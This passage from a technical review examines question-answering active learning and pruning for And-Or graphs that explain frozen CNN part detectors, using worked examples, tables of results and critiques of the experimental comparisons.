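The factor β/N is the same for every candidate and does not affect which one wins. If we also set P to 1 throughout, the program picks the photograph with the largest value of

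gap(x) · Σ exp(−4 · d(I, x))

The sum is a weighted count of similar photographs. The photograph itself counts as 1, a near-copy as almost 1 and a very different photograph as almost 0. Asking about a photograph is therefore expected to help most when the graph explains it badly and many other photographs look like it.

### Three candidates

In a made-up example, sheep A faces away from the camera, as do two others in the collection. Sheep B lies upside down while someone shears it. Sheep C stands side-on, like many others, and the graph already has a template for that view.

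| Photograph | Score gap | Similar photographs | Weighted count | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 at distance 0.1 | 1 + 2 × 0.670 = 2.34 | 14.0 |
| B | 9 | 2 at distance 0.8 | 1 + 2 × 0.041 = 1.08 | 9.7 |
| C | 1 | 5 at distance 0.05 | 1 + 5 × 0.819 = 5.09 | 5.1 |

The program asks about A. The graph fits B even worse, but a box on B would help explain almost no other photograph. C has the most lookalikes, but the graph already explains C nearly as well as it explains the photographs with boxes. If the person chooses Answer 4 for A, the new template should raise the scores of A and its two neighbours, and the program may ask about B next.

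The result depends on the average score of the photographs with boxes, because that average sets the size of every gap. If it were 5 points higher, the gaps would be 11, 14 and 6, and the gains would be 25.7, 15.1 and 30.6, so the program would ask about C instead. Raising all the gaps by the same amount makes them more alike in proportion, so the weighted counts have more influence on which image the program chooses.

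This average is probably too high, because the program chose the latent patterns partly for their high scores on these same photographs. A new template may not score as well on other animals. The rule would then overestimate what a box can achieve and lean further towards common appearances.

The average is also undefined until someone has drawn a box. The published procedure starts with P = 1 and Q = 0 for every photograph, as does the 2018 version. With Q at zero, the divergence and the predicted gain are infinite for every candidate, so the candidates can't be ranked. A person could choose the first photograph at random, or the program could choose the one with the most lookalikes, since the distances depend mainly on the network's activations.

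### Older rules with a different first factor

The weighted count divided by N is the average similarity between a photograph and the whole collection. The 2017 rule therefore has the same form as the rule in *ALdataset*, with the score gap in place of the uncertainty. The KL divergence gives a reason for multiplying the two factors, but the resulting formula closely resembles density-weighted active learning, which favours examples from crowded regions of the pool.

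The score gap differs from uncertainty. Suppose one photograph scores 11 with the side-view template and 10.5 with the front-view template, while another scores 3 and −4. The margin rule would ask about the first photograph because its two best options are nearly tied. But both templates fit that photograph well, so the graph already explains it well whichever one is right. In the second photograph, the side-view template scores much higher than the front-view template but still fits badly. The score gap is larger for this photograph, and the graph is more likely to be missing a template for it.

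Uncertainty about whether the part is present would be even less useful. Nearly every photograph shows a head, so a person would almost always answer "yes".

The rule also resembles selection by expected change, which weights the effect of each possible answer by its probability. Zhang and colleagues leave out the probabilities and assume that the person will draw a box, although Answers 1 and 5 produce none. If there were a 50% chance that the program had already located sheep A's head correctly, the expected gain from asking about A would be half of 14.0, or 7.0. B would then be the better choice if the person were certain to draw a box on it.

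The rule also doesn't account for a click taking less work than drawing a box and naming a template. *Mining Deep And-Or Object Structures via Cost-Sensitive Question-Answer-Based Active Annotations* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a related system that accounts for the work each query takes.

It is not known whether the score gap is a better guide than uncertainty. On the same kind of graph, Zhang and colleagues compared their questions only with boxes on randomly selected photographs. Comparisons with a margin rule and a density-weighted one would have shown how much of the benefit comes from each factor.

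### What the answer is for

The method's use of the answers is more clearly new. Ordinary active learning uses each new label to help retrain the model, but here the network stays frozen, as in 2016, and each answer changes only the explanation built on top of it. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier question-answering systems, which built new object models directly from people's answers.

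Because the weights are fixed, the program can compute each photograph's activations once and reuse them after every answer. Adding a template also leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The top node takes the best-scoring template, so a new branch can raise a photograph's score but cannot lower it. Refining an old branch is riskier because the program may replace patterns that worked well on some of the animals.

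Because of this one-way effect, rising scores are weak evidence of a better explanation. An unnecessary template can also raise them if it happens to fit a few photographs slightly better than the right one does. A person can catch the error by looking at the resulting box, but not from the score alone.

### What a low score can mean

Zhang and colleagues describe the selected photographs as ones whose activations the graph cannot explain, but the program checks only whether the units that the graph predicts will be active are in fact active and in the predicted places.

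Activity that the graph does not predict has no effect on the score. Suppose a sheep wears a bell and some units respond strongly to it. If no latent pattern refers to those units, the score stays the same. The graph leaves this part of the network's response unexplained, but that does not lead the program to ask about it.

A low score can also have causes that a new template would not address. Blur or poor light may weaken the activations, an unusual pose may move them, and a fence in front of the head may hide half of it. The score alone does not distinguish these cases from a head seen from a new angle.

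The 2018 version contains a more direct measure. For each layer of the network, Zhang and colleagues add up the activations of the units that the winning template selected and divide by the layer's total activation. They use this ratio to describe how finished graphs behave on bird photographs, but not to choose questions. It could not easily replace the score. Most of the activity in a photograph of a whole bird has nothing to do with its forehead, so a low ratio is normal even when the graph explains the forehead perfectly.

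The program also overlooks confident mistakes. Suppose the graph wrongly locates a cat's head on a patterned cushion and gives the photograph a score above the average for photographs with boxes. The photograph then has a negative gap, and therefore a negative predicted gain, so the program will not ask about it while any badly fitting photograph remains.

The measure of mismatch does not help here, because P records only whether the part is present. Answers 1 to 4 all set P to 1, whether or not the box was in the right place. The program searches for recall errors, where its explanation fails to cover a head, and hardly looks for precision errors, where the explanation applies by mistake.

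### When lookalikes keep their gaps

Answers 1 and 5 do not change the graph. The photograph leaves the list of candidates, but similar photographs keep the scores they had.

Suppose the person replies that the program had already located the head of sheep A correctly. The scores of A's two neighbours are probably just as low as A's was, and they are probably close to each other. Their predicted gains remain near 14, well above B's 9.7, so the program is likely to ask about both neighbours next, even though the graph may well have placed their heads correctly too.

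The same happens with photographs in which the part is missing. If the edge of the picture cuts off an animal's head, the graph finds a poor match and the gap is large. Answer 5 sets P to 0 for that photograph and slightly lowers P for all the others not yet asked about, by the same amount whether or not they resemble it. Ten photographs of animals in similar poses with their heads cut off by the frame could therefore lead to ten questions and produce no boxes.

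The program already assumes that a new box would affect similar photographs. Spreading the effect of Answers 1 and 5 in the same way, by lowering the gaps of close neighbours, seems a simple remedy. The published rule does not do this, so the experiments may have used more questions than necessary.

The weighted count also wrongly assumes that every neighbour will benefit, even one that the graph already explains well. For example, a fourth photograph, D, might have a gap of 5 and four neighbours at distance 0.1, all of which already score as high as the average photograph with a box. The formula gives D a gain of 5 × (1 + 4 × 0.670) = 18.4, more than A's. If each photograph's score could rise only to that average, D's gain would be 5.

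Such cases may be uncommon, because photographs that activate the last layer in similar ways will often have similar scores. Treating photographs with different templates as infinitely far apart also removes some of these false neighbours. Still, the formula counts a question as improving photographs that need no improvement.

### Rare appearances

The rule deliberately leaves unusual photographs, such as sheep B, for later. Zhang and colleagues argue that people should not spend effort on parts that the graph already explains well or on appearances that seldom occur. They add that common poses share latent patterns with many other animals, which makes the graph less likely to fit the accidental details of a few examples.

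This is sensible if the aim is to locate heads correctly in as many photographs as possible with ten or twenty boxes. It is less satisfactory if the graph is meant to explain the network. A user can't tell from the finished graph that it omits upside-down sheep. The network may have units that respond to them reliably, and a failure on a rare input may be the one that matters most to the user.

How strongly the rule avoids rare appearances depends on the size of the collection. Even a photograph at the greatest possible distance adds exp(−4), or 0.018, to the weighted count, so ten thousand of them add 183. In a collection of that size, an animal with no lookalikes would have a weighted count of about 184, against about 264 for one with a hundred lookalikes at distance 0.05. The common animal's advantage is then only a factor of 1.4, so a rare animal with a gap 50% larger would come first.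 Ignoring photographs assigned to other templates reduces the amount that distant photographs add, but much of it remains if most of the collection shares one template.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the program tends to find new templates at first, because appearances missing from the graph score lowest. Later, when the graph covers the common appearances, the questions should turn towards improving existing templates. The paper's figures for the PASCAL animals allow a rough check of this. They give the average number of templates per part after every five boxes. Each new template starts with one box, so the increase shows how many of the latest five boxes started a new template.

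| Boxes drawn | Average number of templates | Share of the latest five boxes that started a template |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.15 | 63% |
| 10 | 5.95 | 56% |
| 15 | 8.52 | 51% |
| 20 | 11.16 | 53% |
| 25 | 13.55 | 48% |
| 30 | 15.83 | 46% |

The share of boxes that went to appearances the annotator considered new fell slowly, and was still nearly half between the 25th and the 30th box. At that point, the average template was based on fewer than two boxes, and the graph for a single part contained about 61,000 latent patterns.

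There are several possible reasons. An animal's head may have more than 15 common appearances. The annotators may have divided them too finely, which is easy to do because the boundaries between templates are vague. Or the program may have exhausted the common appearances and begun to reach the rare ones after all. The counts don't show which of these explanations is right. But the graph was still growing after 30 boxes, so anyone using this method has to decide when to stop asking. The published procedure includes no rule for that.

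## What the experiments measured, and what they compared (2017–2018)

Zhang and colleagues judged their graphs by how accurately they locate a part of an animal in new photographs. High accuracy shows that the units in the graph help predict where the part is, but it is weaker evidence that the graph explains what the network does with those units.

### Three sets of animals and thirteen competitors

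As in 2016, Zhang and colleagues built the graphs on nine layers of a frozen VGG-16 network, adjusted separately for each category. The tests covered 37 categories: six PASCAL animals, 30 ImageNet animals, and the birds of CUB200-2011, which again counted as one category. The target parts were the head, neck and nose (or muzzle or beak) for the PASCAL animals, the head for the ImageNet animals, and the forehead for the CUB birds.

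The experiments used two measures, both of which had been used in 2016. The first was the distance error as a fraction of the animal's diagonal. The second was the share of parts located correctly, meaning with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. If a method proposed several boxes, only the one with the highest confidence counted.

Zhang and colleagues again cropped the test photographs to the true box around the animal. This makes finding a part easier, because the head of a standing sheep, for example, tends to be in one of two corners of the box. The paper doesn't include a baseline that always guesses the part's average position, which would have been useful.

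It does include thirteen others:

- two versions of Fast-RCNN, one trained directly on the part boxes and one trained first on the category's object boxes;
- the single-filter method of Simon and colleagues, applied to the original VGG-16 and to the adjusted one;
- three older part models that learn from complete sets of part boxes;
- an interactive part model from 2011;
- four simple classifiers that sort image patches into "part" and "not part", using features from VGG-16 or from one of two other networks;
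- the And-Or graph itself, built from boxes on randomly selected photographs.

All thirteen used object boxes as well as part boxes, at least to crop the animals.

### The bird photographs

Zhang and colleagues tested the graph both with and without questions on only one dataset, the CUB birds. The table shows seven of the 13 results they report.

| Method | Part boxes | Questions | Average distance error |
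|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-RCNN, part boxes only | 60 | none | 0.3105 |
| Single filter, original VGG-16 | 60 | none | 0.2446 |
| Interactive part model | 60 | not given | 0.2011 |
| Fast-RCNN, object boxes first | 60 | none | 0.1989 |
| And-Or graph, random photographs | 20 | none | 0.1084 |
| And-Or graph with questions | 10 | 28 | 0.0626 |
| And-Or graph with questions | 20 | 112 | 0.0434 |

If a bird's bounding box had a 500-pixel diagonal, the better Fast-RCNN would miss the centre of the forehead by 99 pixels on average, the graph with random boxes by 54 pixels, and the graph with 112 questions by 22 pixels.

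With 20 boxes each, the graph built using questions had 60% less error than the graph built using random boxes. It still did clearly better with half as many boxes.

However, twenty random boxes in 2017 did only about as well as three boxes in the 2016 experiments, and much worse than twelve. In 2016, a graph for the same part of the same birds had an error of 0.112 with three boxes and 0.076 with twelve, without any questions. One likely reason is that in 2016 a person chose three templates beforehand and gave each the same number of boxes, while a random draw can produce several templates with one box each and miss some views. The test procedures may also have differed in detail.

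Compared with the twelve boxes of 2016, ten boxes and 28 questions reduced the error by only about 17%, from 0.076 to 0.063. The questions may therefore have mainly replaced the work of looking through the photographs and picking out the typical views by hand. This is still useful because that work takes time and is harder with a large collection, but the benefit is smaller than it appears in the comparison with random boxes.

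An average error also doesn't show how the improvement came about. An error of 0.108 could mean that the graph misses every forehead by about a tenth of the diagonal, or that it misses 90% of them by 0.05 and places the other 10% near the tail, with an error of 0.63. If the questions work as intended, by adding templates for views that the graph lacks, most of the gain should come from removing these large errors. Zhang and colleagues give only averages, so we can't check this. They also give one figure per setting and don't report how much it would vary with a different annotator or another random draw.

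### How many boxes the method saves

According to the abstract, the method matched or outperformed Fast-RCNN with about a sixth to a third of the part annotations. The introduction gives a more striking example, in which the method did better with 11 boxes than a baseline did with 60. This example comes from a graph of the results for heads on PASCAL, although the paper's closing section attributes it to ImageNet.

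The saving depends heavily on the measure. The next table compares the method with the better-trained Fast-RCNN, which always had 30 boxes. The last column is a rough estimate of how many boxes the method would need to match Fast-RCNN, assuming its results change linearly between the published points. The shares of correctly located parts for ImageNet come from the 2018 version by Zhang and colleagues.

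| Parts | Measure | Fast-RCNN, 30 boxes | Graph, 10 boxes | Graph, 20 boxes | Graph, 30 boxes | Boxes needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL heads | distance | 0.161 | 0.148 | – | – | 10 or fewer |
| PASCAL necks | distance | 0.244 | 0.152 | – | – | 10 or fewer |
| PASCAL noses | distance | 0.297 | 0.164 | – | – | 10 or fewer |
| ImageNet heads | distance | 0.1045 | 0.1126 | 0.0965 | 0.0909 | about 15 |
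| PASCAL parts | % correct | 45.7 | 33.0 | 47.2 | 50.5 | about 19 |
| ImageNet heads | % correct | 68.6 | 53.0 | 64.9 | 71.1 | about 26 |

The distances measured on PASCAL easily support the claim that the method needs a third as many boxes as Fast-RCNN. However, it needs almost as many boxes as Fast-RCNN to locate the same share of heads correctly on ImageNet.

To compensate for the graph's fixed box sizes, Zhang and colleagues trained a Fast-RCNN on the boxes that people had drawn while answering questions, and used it to refine the graph's proposals. A candidate box's final score is the sum of the graph's score, five times the Fast-RCNN score, and a term that depends on the box's distance from the position the graph proposed. The two rows with percentages describe this combination, and the paper gives none for the graph alone. The combination did considerably worse with ten boxes than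 Fast-RCNN did with 30, but when both had 30, it scored higher by 4.8 percentage points on PASCAL and 2.5 on ImageNet.

On PASCAL, Fast-RCNN's distance error rises from 0.161 for heads to 0.297 for noses, while the graph's rises only from 0.148 to 0.164. A nose is small, so a detector has few pixels to go on, but the graph can also use patterns around the nose, such as the eyes, to infer its position. This is a good way to locate a nose, though it means many units in the "nose" graph may respond to something else.

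The results also varied widely between animals. With 30 boxes each, the graph had a lower distance error than Fast-RCNN for 19 of the 30 ImageNet animals. Its error for lobsters was about half of Fast-RCNN's (0.136 against 0.253), but for sheep it was twice as large (0.126 against 0.062). For ten animals, the graph's error was higher with 30 boxes than with 20. Most of these increases were tiny, but for antelopes the error rose from 0.067 to 0.083. The increases may come from an unnecessary template, a refinement that replaced good patterns, or chance, which cannot be ruled out because the paper reports no repeated runs.

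### Separating the frozen network from the questions

Unlike Fast-RCNN, the method mines the part from a frozen network instead of training a detector on the boxes, and it collects the boxes through questions. We can sort the methods by these two properties to see what each contributes. The figures are distance errors on the CUB birds.

| | Boxes collected without questions | Boxes collected with a person correcting the model |
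|---|---|---|
| Part model learned from the boxes | Fast-RCNN: 0.1989 with 60 boxes | Interactive part model: 0.2011 with 60 boxes |
| Part model mined from a frozen network | And-Or graph: 0.1084 with 20 boxes | And-Or graph: 0.0434 with 20 boxes |

In the left column, the error falls from 0.1989 for Fast-RCNN to 0.1084 for the method without questions, which uses a third of the boxes. This drop is 58% of the gap between Fast-RCNN and the full method, and the questions account for the other 42%. The split is approximate because the first two methods differ in almost every respect, including the number of boxes.

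Mining a frozen network does not guarantee a low error. The single-filter method also mines one, and its error with 60 boxes was 0.2446, worse than Fast-RCNN's. Two of the simple classifiers applied a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, to features from the adjusted VGG-16, and their errors were 0.2786 and 0.3360. So the graph's advantage probably comes from how it combines thousands of small patterns and from its use of unlabelled photographs to decide which to keep.

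The comparison also shows the effect of weak supervision from object boxes. Training on them first reduced Fast-RCNN's error from 0.3105 to 0.1989 on the CUB birds and from 0.1252 to 0.1045 on the ImageNet animals. On PASCAL with ten boxes, the error fell from 0.301 to 0.232 for heads but rose from 0.275 to 0.309 for necks and from 0.363 to 0.379 for noses. Learning what whole animals look like seems to help a detector find heads more than smaller or less clearly bounded parts. The single-filter method got slightly worse on both the birds and the ImageNet animals when it used the network adjusted with object boxes. Since the better version of Fast-RCNN was also trained on object boxes, access to them cannot by itself explain why the graph did better.

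The top right of the table is its least satisfactory part. *Strong Supervision From Weak Annotation*, by Branson, Perona and Belongie, is the source of the interactive model. The model proposes labels for a new example so that the person has less to do, and is then updated with the finished label. This speeds up the labelling of an image but does not choose which image to label. The interactive model did better than the two similar part models without interaction (0.2504 and 0.3215), but these also differ from it in other ways.

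Zhang and colleagues could have filled this gap, because their combined method already included a Fast-RCNN trained on boxes collected through questions. Reporting its results alone, next to those of Fast-RCNN trained on the same number of random boxes, would have shown whether the choice of photographs helps an ordinary detector as much as it helps the graph. If it does, the questions are good active learning in general; otherwise, they may be finding gaps that are specific to the graph.

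Only the two results in the bottom row, which cover one part of one category, isolate the effect of asking questions, because they use the same kind of graph, the same network and the same number of boxes.

Even this comparison tests two things together, because the program ranks the photographs by expected gain and the person draws a box only if the program's proposal is wrong. An annotator with randomly selected photographs draws a box on every one, including those that the graph already handles well. Showing photographs in random order but asking the same question about each would separate the two effects, since the person would still draw boxes only to correct errors. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the 60% reduction comes from the ranking formula and how much from having a person reject the graph's mistakes.

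### What the questions cost

People answered more questions than they drew boxes in every experiment for which Zhang and colleagues report both counts. They report neither count for the ImageNet animals.

| Part | Boxes | Questions | Questions without a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL heads | 10 | 14.7 | 32% |
| PASCAL necks | 10 | 24.5 | 59% |
| PASCAL noses | 10 | 23.8 | 58% |
| CUB foreheads, first ten boxes | 10 | 28 | 64% |
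| CUB foreheads, next ten boxes | 10 | 84 | 88% |

The PASCAL figures are averages over the six animals.

The paper does not report how many of the questions without a box confirmed the graph's proposal and how many showed that the part was missing. In the last row, 74 of the 84 photographs that the program ranked highest led to one of these two answers. If most of them showed birds whose foreheads the graph had found correctly, a low score had become a poor sign of an error. This may be partly because photographs that resemble a confirmed one keep their low scores.

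These figures also help assess the ranking. If the graph was wrong on at least 12% of the remaining photographs at that stage, asking about them in random order would have found ten errors in 84 questions or fewer. The errors found through the ranking could still be more useful, because it is meant to pick photographs that resemble many others.

Checking a proposed box should take less time than drawing a new one, but Zhang and colleagues measured neither. We can at least work out when the questions pay off. Let r be the time it takes to judge a proposal, divided by the time it takes to draw a box. Ten boxes and 28 questions then cost as much as 10 + 28r boxes. This is less than the cost of 20 random boxes if

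10 + 28r < 20, so r < 0.36

The graph with ten boxes and 28 questions was also more accurate, so it was better in both respects when r was below about 0.36. For 20 boxes and 112 questions, compared with the 60 boxes of Fast-RCNN, the condition is 20 + 112r < 60, which gives the same limit. A person can probably judge whether a forehead is in the right place in a second or two, but they also have to decide which of a dozen loosely defined templates it belongs to, which could take much longer.

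The later questions brought a smaller return. The first ten boxes and 28 questions gave an error of 0.0626, and another ten boxes and 84 questions reduced it by 31%. If each question counts as a fifth of a box (r = 0.2), the first stage would be equivalent to about 16 boxes and the second to about 27. Counting only the boxes hides this difference, because each stage used ten. Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how the graph will be used.

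### Whether finding a head explains the network

Accurate localization is good reason to believe that the graph's units are related to heads, and there would be little reason to believe this if the graph failed to locate them. It also shows that the relation holds in photographs nobody has labelled, which a few striking examples could not show.

But a model can locate heads very well without explaining VGG-16. Fast-RCNN, for example, located sheep heads twice as accurately as the graph did. Any unit whose activation helps predict where the head is improves the score, and some of the patterns lie outside the part. A unit that responds to necks helps locate heads, so it improves the score, but it would be false to say that the unit responds to heads.

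Researchers usually treat an explanation's understandability, or how well people can follow it, as separate from its fidelity, or how closely it reflects the model's behaviour. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* and describe two ways to test the fidelity of explanations that highlight regions of an image. One measures how well the regions overlap with outlines that people drew. The other removes the highlighted regions and measures how much the model's prediction changes.

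The experiments of 2017 and 2018 resemble the first kind of test. Overlap with a human outline shows fidelity only if the network relies on what the person outlined. Suppose the person outlined a sheep's head, but the network recognised sheep by their wool alone. An explanation that pointed to the head would score well on overlap and still be wrong. Removing the head from the image would reveal the mistake, because the network would still recognise the sheep.

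Wan and colleagues ran a removal test of this kind on CUB bird images for a dozen methods that produce heatmaps, which colour an image by how much each region affects the result. EigenCAM highlighted 30% of the image and GradCAM only 23%. Yet removing the pixels that GradCAM ranked highest lowered the network's confidence about twice as much as removing those that EigenCAM ranked highest (0.177 against 0.088). This would have been hard to predict from looking at the heatmaps. Wan and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough.

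The same survey describes an And-Or graph of this kind as revealing how object parts contribute to the network's decisions. The published experiments don't support such a strong claim. Zhang and colleagues report no experiment in which they change the network's activations. One such experiment could set the units that the graph selects for a sheep's head to zero and record how far the network's confidence in "sheep" falls, then repeat this with equally active units from elsewhere in the same layers. A much larger fall for the head units would be evidence that the network uses them as the graph suggests.

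### Measuring the activations directly

The 2018 version does look inside the network. For graphs built from different numbers of boxes, Zhang and colleagues examined the units that the winning template selects in CUB photographs. They first divided each activation by the average level of its feature map, so that filters with generally strong responses would not dominate, and then calculated three quantities for each layer:

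- energy ratio = (sum of the selected activations) / (sum of all activations in the layer)
- relative magnitude = (average selected activation) / (average activation in the layer)
- strongly active share = the fraction of latent patterns whose selected unit is more active than the layer's average

For example, suppose a layer has 100 units with a total activation of 100, so the average is 1. The template has four patterns in this layer, and they select units with activations of 5, 4, 2.5 and 0.5. The sum is 12, so the energy ratio is 0.12. The average selected activation is 3, which makes the relative magnitude 3. Three of the four exceed the layer's average, so the strongly active share is 0.75.

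The energy ratio comes closest to measuring how much of the network's response the graph covers, but it has no obvious target value. An increase in the ratio with the number of boxes would also be inconclusive, because the graph could just be selecting more units.

The other two quantities have a different weakness. The program chooses the patterns and their units partly for strong activation, so the selected units should be more active than average even if they had nothing to do with foreheads. It would be fairer to place regions of the same size at random in the same feature maps, pick the best unit from each, and compare the selected units' activation with theirs.

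Zhang and colleagues also used a separate network to turn the selected activations back into images, and collected the image patches on which each latent pattern scored highest. They conclude from the patches that each pattern corresponds to a specific shape across different photographs. Some of the reconstructed regions belong to the head and others to its surroundings. Because the patches include only the highest-scoring inputs, they do not show what else a pattern responds to more weakly.

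On the PASCAL animals, the graph was still gaining templates after 30 boxes, and its latent patterns had become slightly broader, from 92 candidate units each to 99. Accuracy improved more slowly as boxes were added, at least on ImageNet, where the distance error fell by 0.0161 between 10 and 20 boxes but by only 0.0056 between 20 and 30. For someone who wants to find heads, the main drawback of a larger graph is the extra computing time. A reader who wants to understand the network gets a longer list of templates, which may or may not correspond to real differences in how it responds.

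### Locating parts with few labels in 2026

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. VGG-16 dates from the early 2010s, and newer methods start from networks trained on far more images, often without human labels. Many of these methods still keep the network frozen.

*FROST* (2026) outlines objects and parts using features from DINOv3, a frozen image network, without further training. With one labelled example, it reached a mean IoU of 39.1% on PACO-Part, a collection of object parts. On whole objects, its results ranged from 70.1% on a collection based on PASCAL to 32.8% on LVIS, which has many more kinds of object. Parts were thus harder to outline than the familiar objects in PASCAL, but easier than the objects in LVIS. *SegPFN* (2026), which also needs no further training, reported a mean IoU of 60.09% across two collections of parts with three labelled examples. FROST, the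 best of the three competing methods it was tested against, reached 59.22% with five examples.

The newer methods use three examples, as few as Zhang and colleagues used in 2016, and return the outline of a part instead of a box of fixed size. The newer methods' scores are average IoUs, whereas the earlier scores are the percentage of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, so the two can't be compared directly.

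Other methods use no part labels. *DisParQ* (2026) groups the features of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, into recurring parts. On CUB birds, its error in predicting the marked positions of parts was 9.36. PDiscoFormer, which was trained with the birds' species labels, had errors between 2.87 and 4.44, depending on the number of parts. Some of this difference is due to PDiscoFormer's larger input images and its separate category for background. Even so, labels for whole images, the kind of weak supervision the 2017 method relied on, clearly still help a great deal in finding parts.

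These errors are not directly comparable with the 0.0434 from 2017. All of them come from CUB birds, but the newer figures cover many marked points, while the older one covers only the forehead. Also, according to *Unsupervised Monocular 3D Keypoint Discovery from Multi-View Diffusion Priors* (2025), normalized distances on these birds are so sensitive to how tightly the photographs are cropped that scores from different papers are hard to compare.

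*Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025) reports that finding parts without labels is still much harder than finding whole objects, a difficulty that Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2017.

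## Other ways of asking people: pruning, mixed questions and user-defined concepts (2017–2021)

The 2017 question-answering system shows a person one photograph at a time and offers five answers. Three systems published between 2017 and 2021 let people tell a program which of its latent patterns are wrong, whether an image is worth learning from, or which concept an explanation should use.

Zhang and Zhu group the question-answering system and the pruning method described next under the heading "middle-to-end learning". A program turns a network's middle layers into a structure that people can read, such as an And-Or graph. People correct the structure, and the result becomes a new model, such as one that locates heads. Ordinary end-to-end learning instead adjusts the whole network until it produces the right outputs, and nobody specifies what the middle layers should represent. Middle-to-end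 learning is meant to need few annotations, because people can point directly at a mistake instead of supplying examples until training happens to remove it.

### Removing patterns that do not belong

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Interactively Transferring CNN Patterns for Part Localization*, begin with the graph of 2016, built from three templates with one box each. Some of its latent patterns respond to the background or to a peculiarity of one animal, like the ear tag in the earlier example. The pruning method removes such patterns in four steps:

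1. The program uses the graph to find the part in a photograph that already has a box, and records which unit each latent pattern selects.
2. It sets the activations that no pattern uses to zero and passes the rest to a second network, which turns them back into a picture.
3. A person marks the regions of this picture that do not help to locate the part.
4. The program removes the patterns that depend mainly on the marked regions.

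The second network learns beforehand to reconstruct photographs of the category from their activations. There are three such networks, one for each group of layers, so that fine details and large shapes appear in separate pictures. These pictures show only roughly where a pattern responds, so the fourth step uses a more exact test. The program calculates how much a small change in each pixel p would change the pattern's score S. It removes a pattern if the pattern's position lies in the marked area and

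Σ |∂S/∂p| over marked pixels > Σ |∂S/∂p| over all other pixels

Suppose a person marks a fence in a picture. A pattern on the fence, with a sum of 30 inside the marked area and 12 outside, is dropped from the graph. A second pattern at the edge of the fence, with 15 inside and 20 outside, stays because it depends more on the rest of the picture.

People should mark different areas depending on the layer. For low-layer patterns, they usually mark everything outside the box around the part, because these patterns respond to small details and a background can easily trigger them. For high-layer patterns, they mainly mark the background outside the animal, because these patterns can help find the part from its surroundings. A pattern on a sheep's neck can therefore remain in the graph for the head if it comes from a high layer, but usually not if it comes from a low one.

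The program could apply the rule for low layers with almost no human help, since it already has the box. The paper does not test a version that does this, which would have shown how much human judgement adds.

The next table gives the average distance error, as a fraction of the animal's diagonal, for graphs built from three boxes.

| Part | Before pruning | After pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
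| ImageNet heads | 0.135 | 0.115 | 15% |
| PASCAL heads | 0.177 | 0.146 | 18% |
| CUB foreheads | 0.0915 | 0.0878 | 4% |

Pruning reduced the error for all 30 ImageNet animals, all six PASCAL heads, the birds and 12 other PASCAL parts, such as a dog's nose and a horse's ear. This consistency is stronger evidence than the averages. The gain on the birds is too small to mean much by itself. The 2016 experiments gave an error of 0.112 for the same unpruned method, part and number of boxes, so two runs of one method differed by more than five times the gain from pruning.

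Zhang and colleagues also pruned graphs made from a second type of pattern, which another method finds without any part labels. The error was slightly lower on the birds, at 0.0860, but higher on PASCAL heads, at 0.175. They do not give the error before pruning for this type, so it is unknown whether pruning helped.

Unlike the question-answering experiments, this study measured people's time. Drawing a box took 3.4 seconds per image and pruning took 12.3 seconds. Pruning three images therefore took about 37 seconds, enough time to draw 11 more boxes.

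The question-answering results give an idea of what the extra boxes would have achieved. With ten boxes, the question-answering system had an error of 0.113 on ImageNet heads and 0.148 on PASCAL heads, almost the same as the pruned graphs with three boxes. On the birds, its error was clearly lower, at 0.063 compared with 0.088 for the pruned graphs. Drawing ten boxes takes 34 seconds, plus the time for the questions, so pruning reduces the number of boxes but probably doesn't save much time.

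Pruning removes patterns that match the wrong things but, unlike the question-answering system, it cannot add a template for a sheep seen from behind. It also depends on what is visible in three photographs, so it will not remove a pattern that makes mistakes only on other animals. A natural next step would be to prune each new template that the question-answering system adds.

Pruning can make an explanation of a network less accurate. Zhang and Zhu describe a network that predicted whether a person wore lipstick partly from features unrelated to the mouth, such as the eyes. Masking the mouth or pasting in another one hardly changed the network's score. If someone pruned the eye patterns from an explanation of that network, the explanation would look more sensible but would omit features the network used.

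### Choosing among several kinds of question

Zhang and colleagues' 2017 cost-sensitive system builds a nine-layer And-Or graph from web image search results. The top layers distinguish categories and poses, the middle layers describe the parts of each pose, and the bottom layers divide each part into small shapes and textures. People named some of the parts, while others are unnamed patterns that recur across many images.

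This graph uses hand-designed image features instead of a neural network's activations, so it does not explain a network. Its relevance lies in how the program decides what to ask. It can put six types of question to people:

- which parts an object has in a given pose;
- what those parts are called;
- whether the graph has located the parts correctly in an image;
- where a wrongly located part really is, which requires a box;
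- whether an image shows a given category and pose;
- what a new pose looks like, which requires an instructor to label a first example.

The program combines these into four routines, which the paper calls storylines.

| Routine | What people do |
|---|---|
| Retrain the classifier for a pose | Nothing |
| Check the parts of a pose | Judge the proposed positions and draw boxes for the wrong ones |
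| Collect more images of a pose | Answer yes or no for ten candidate images, then check the parts |
| Add a new pose | Label a first example, answer yes-or-no questions about similar images, then label the parts |

Each action has an effort score: 1 for a yes-or-no judgement, 5 for a box, 50 for the first example of a new pose and 0.01 for each object that the computer processes. The five-to-one ratio between boxes and judgements reflects how long people took in these experiments. If judging the template adds little time, a judgement takes about 0.2 times as long as a box, which is well below the question-answering system's break-even point of about 0.36.

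The program tries to minimise a quantity called the risk. Writing Q for the sequence of routines it has carried out,

Risk(Q) = Loss(graph after Q) + Cost(Q)

The loss is an average over images and has two components. The generative loss is high when even the correct interpretation of an image fits the graph badly. The discriminative loss is high when the graph prefers a wrong category or puts the parts in the wrong places. Searching every possible sequence of routines would take too long, so at each step the program picks the routine with the largest value of

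(share of images with this pose) × (predicted fall in loss) / (cost)

It predicts how much the loss will fall based on what happened when it previously applied the same routine to the same pose. The following example, with invented losses, shows three options for a graph of horses with four named parts. The costs use the weights above.

| Option | Share of images | Predicted fall | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
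|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the side view | 0.6 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.010 |
| Check the parts of the side view | 0.6 | 0.6 | 24 | 0.015 |
| Add a view from behind | 0.2 | 3 | 105 | 0.006 |

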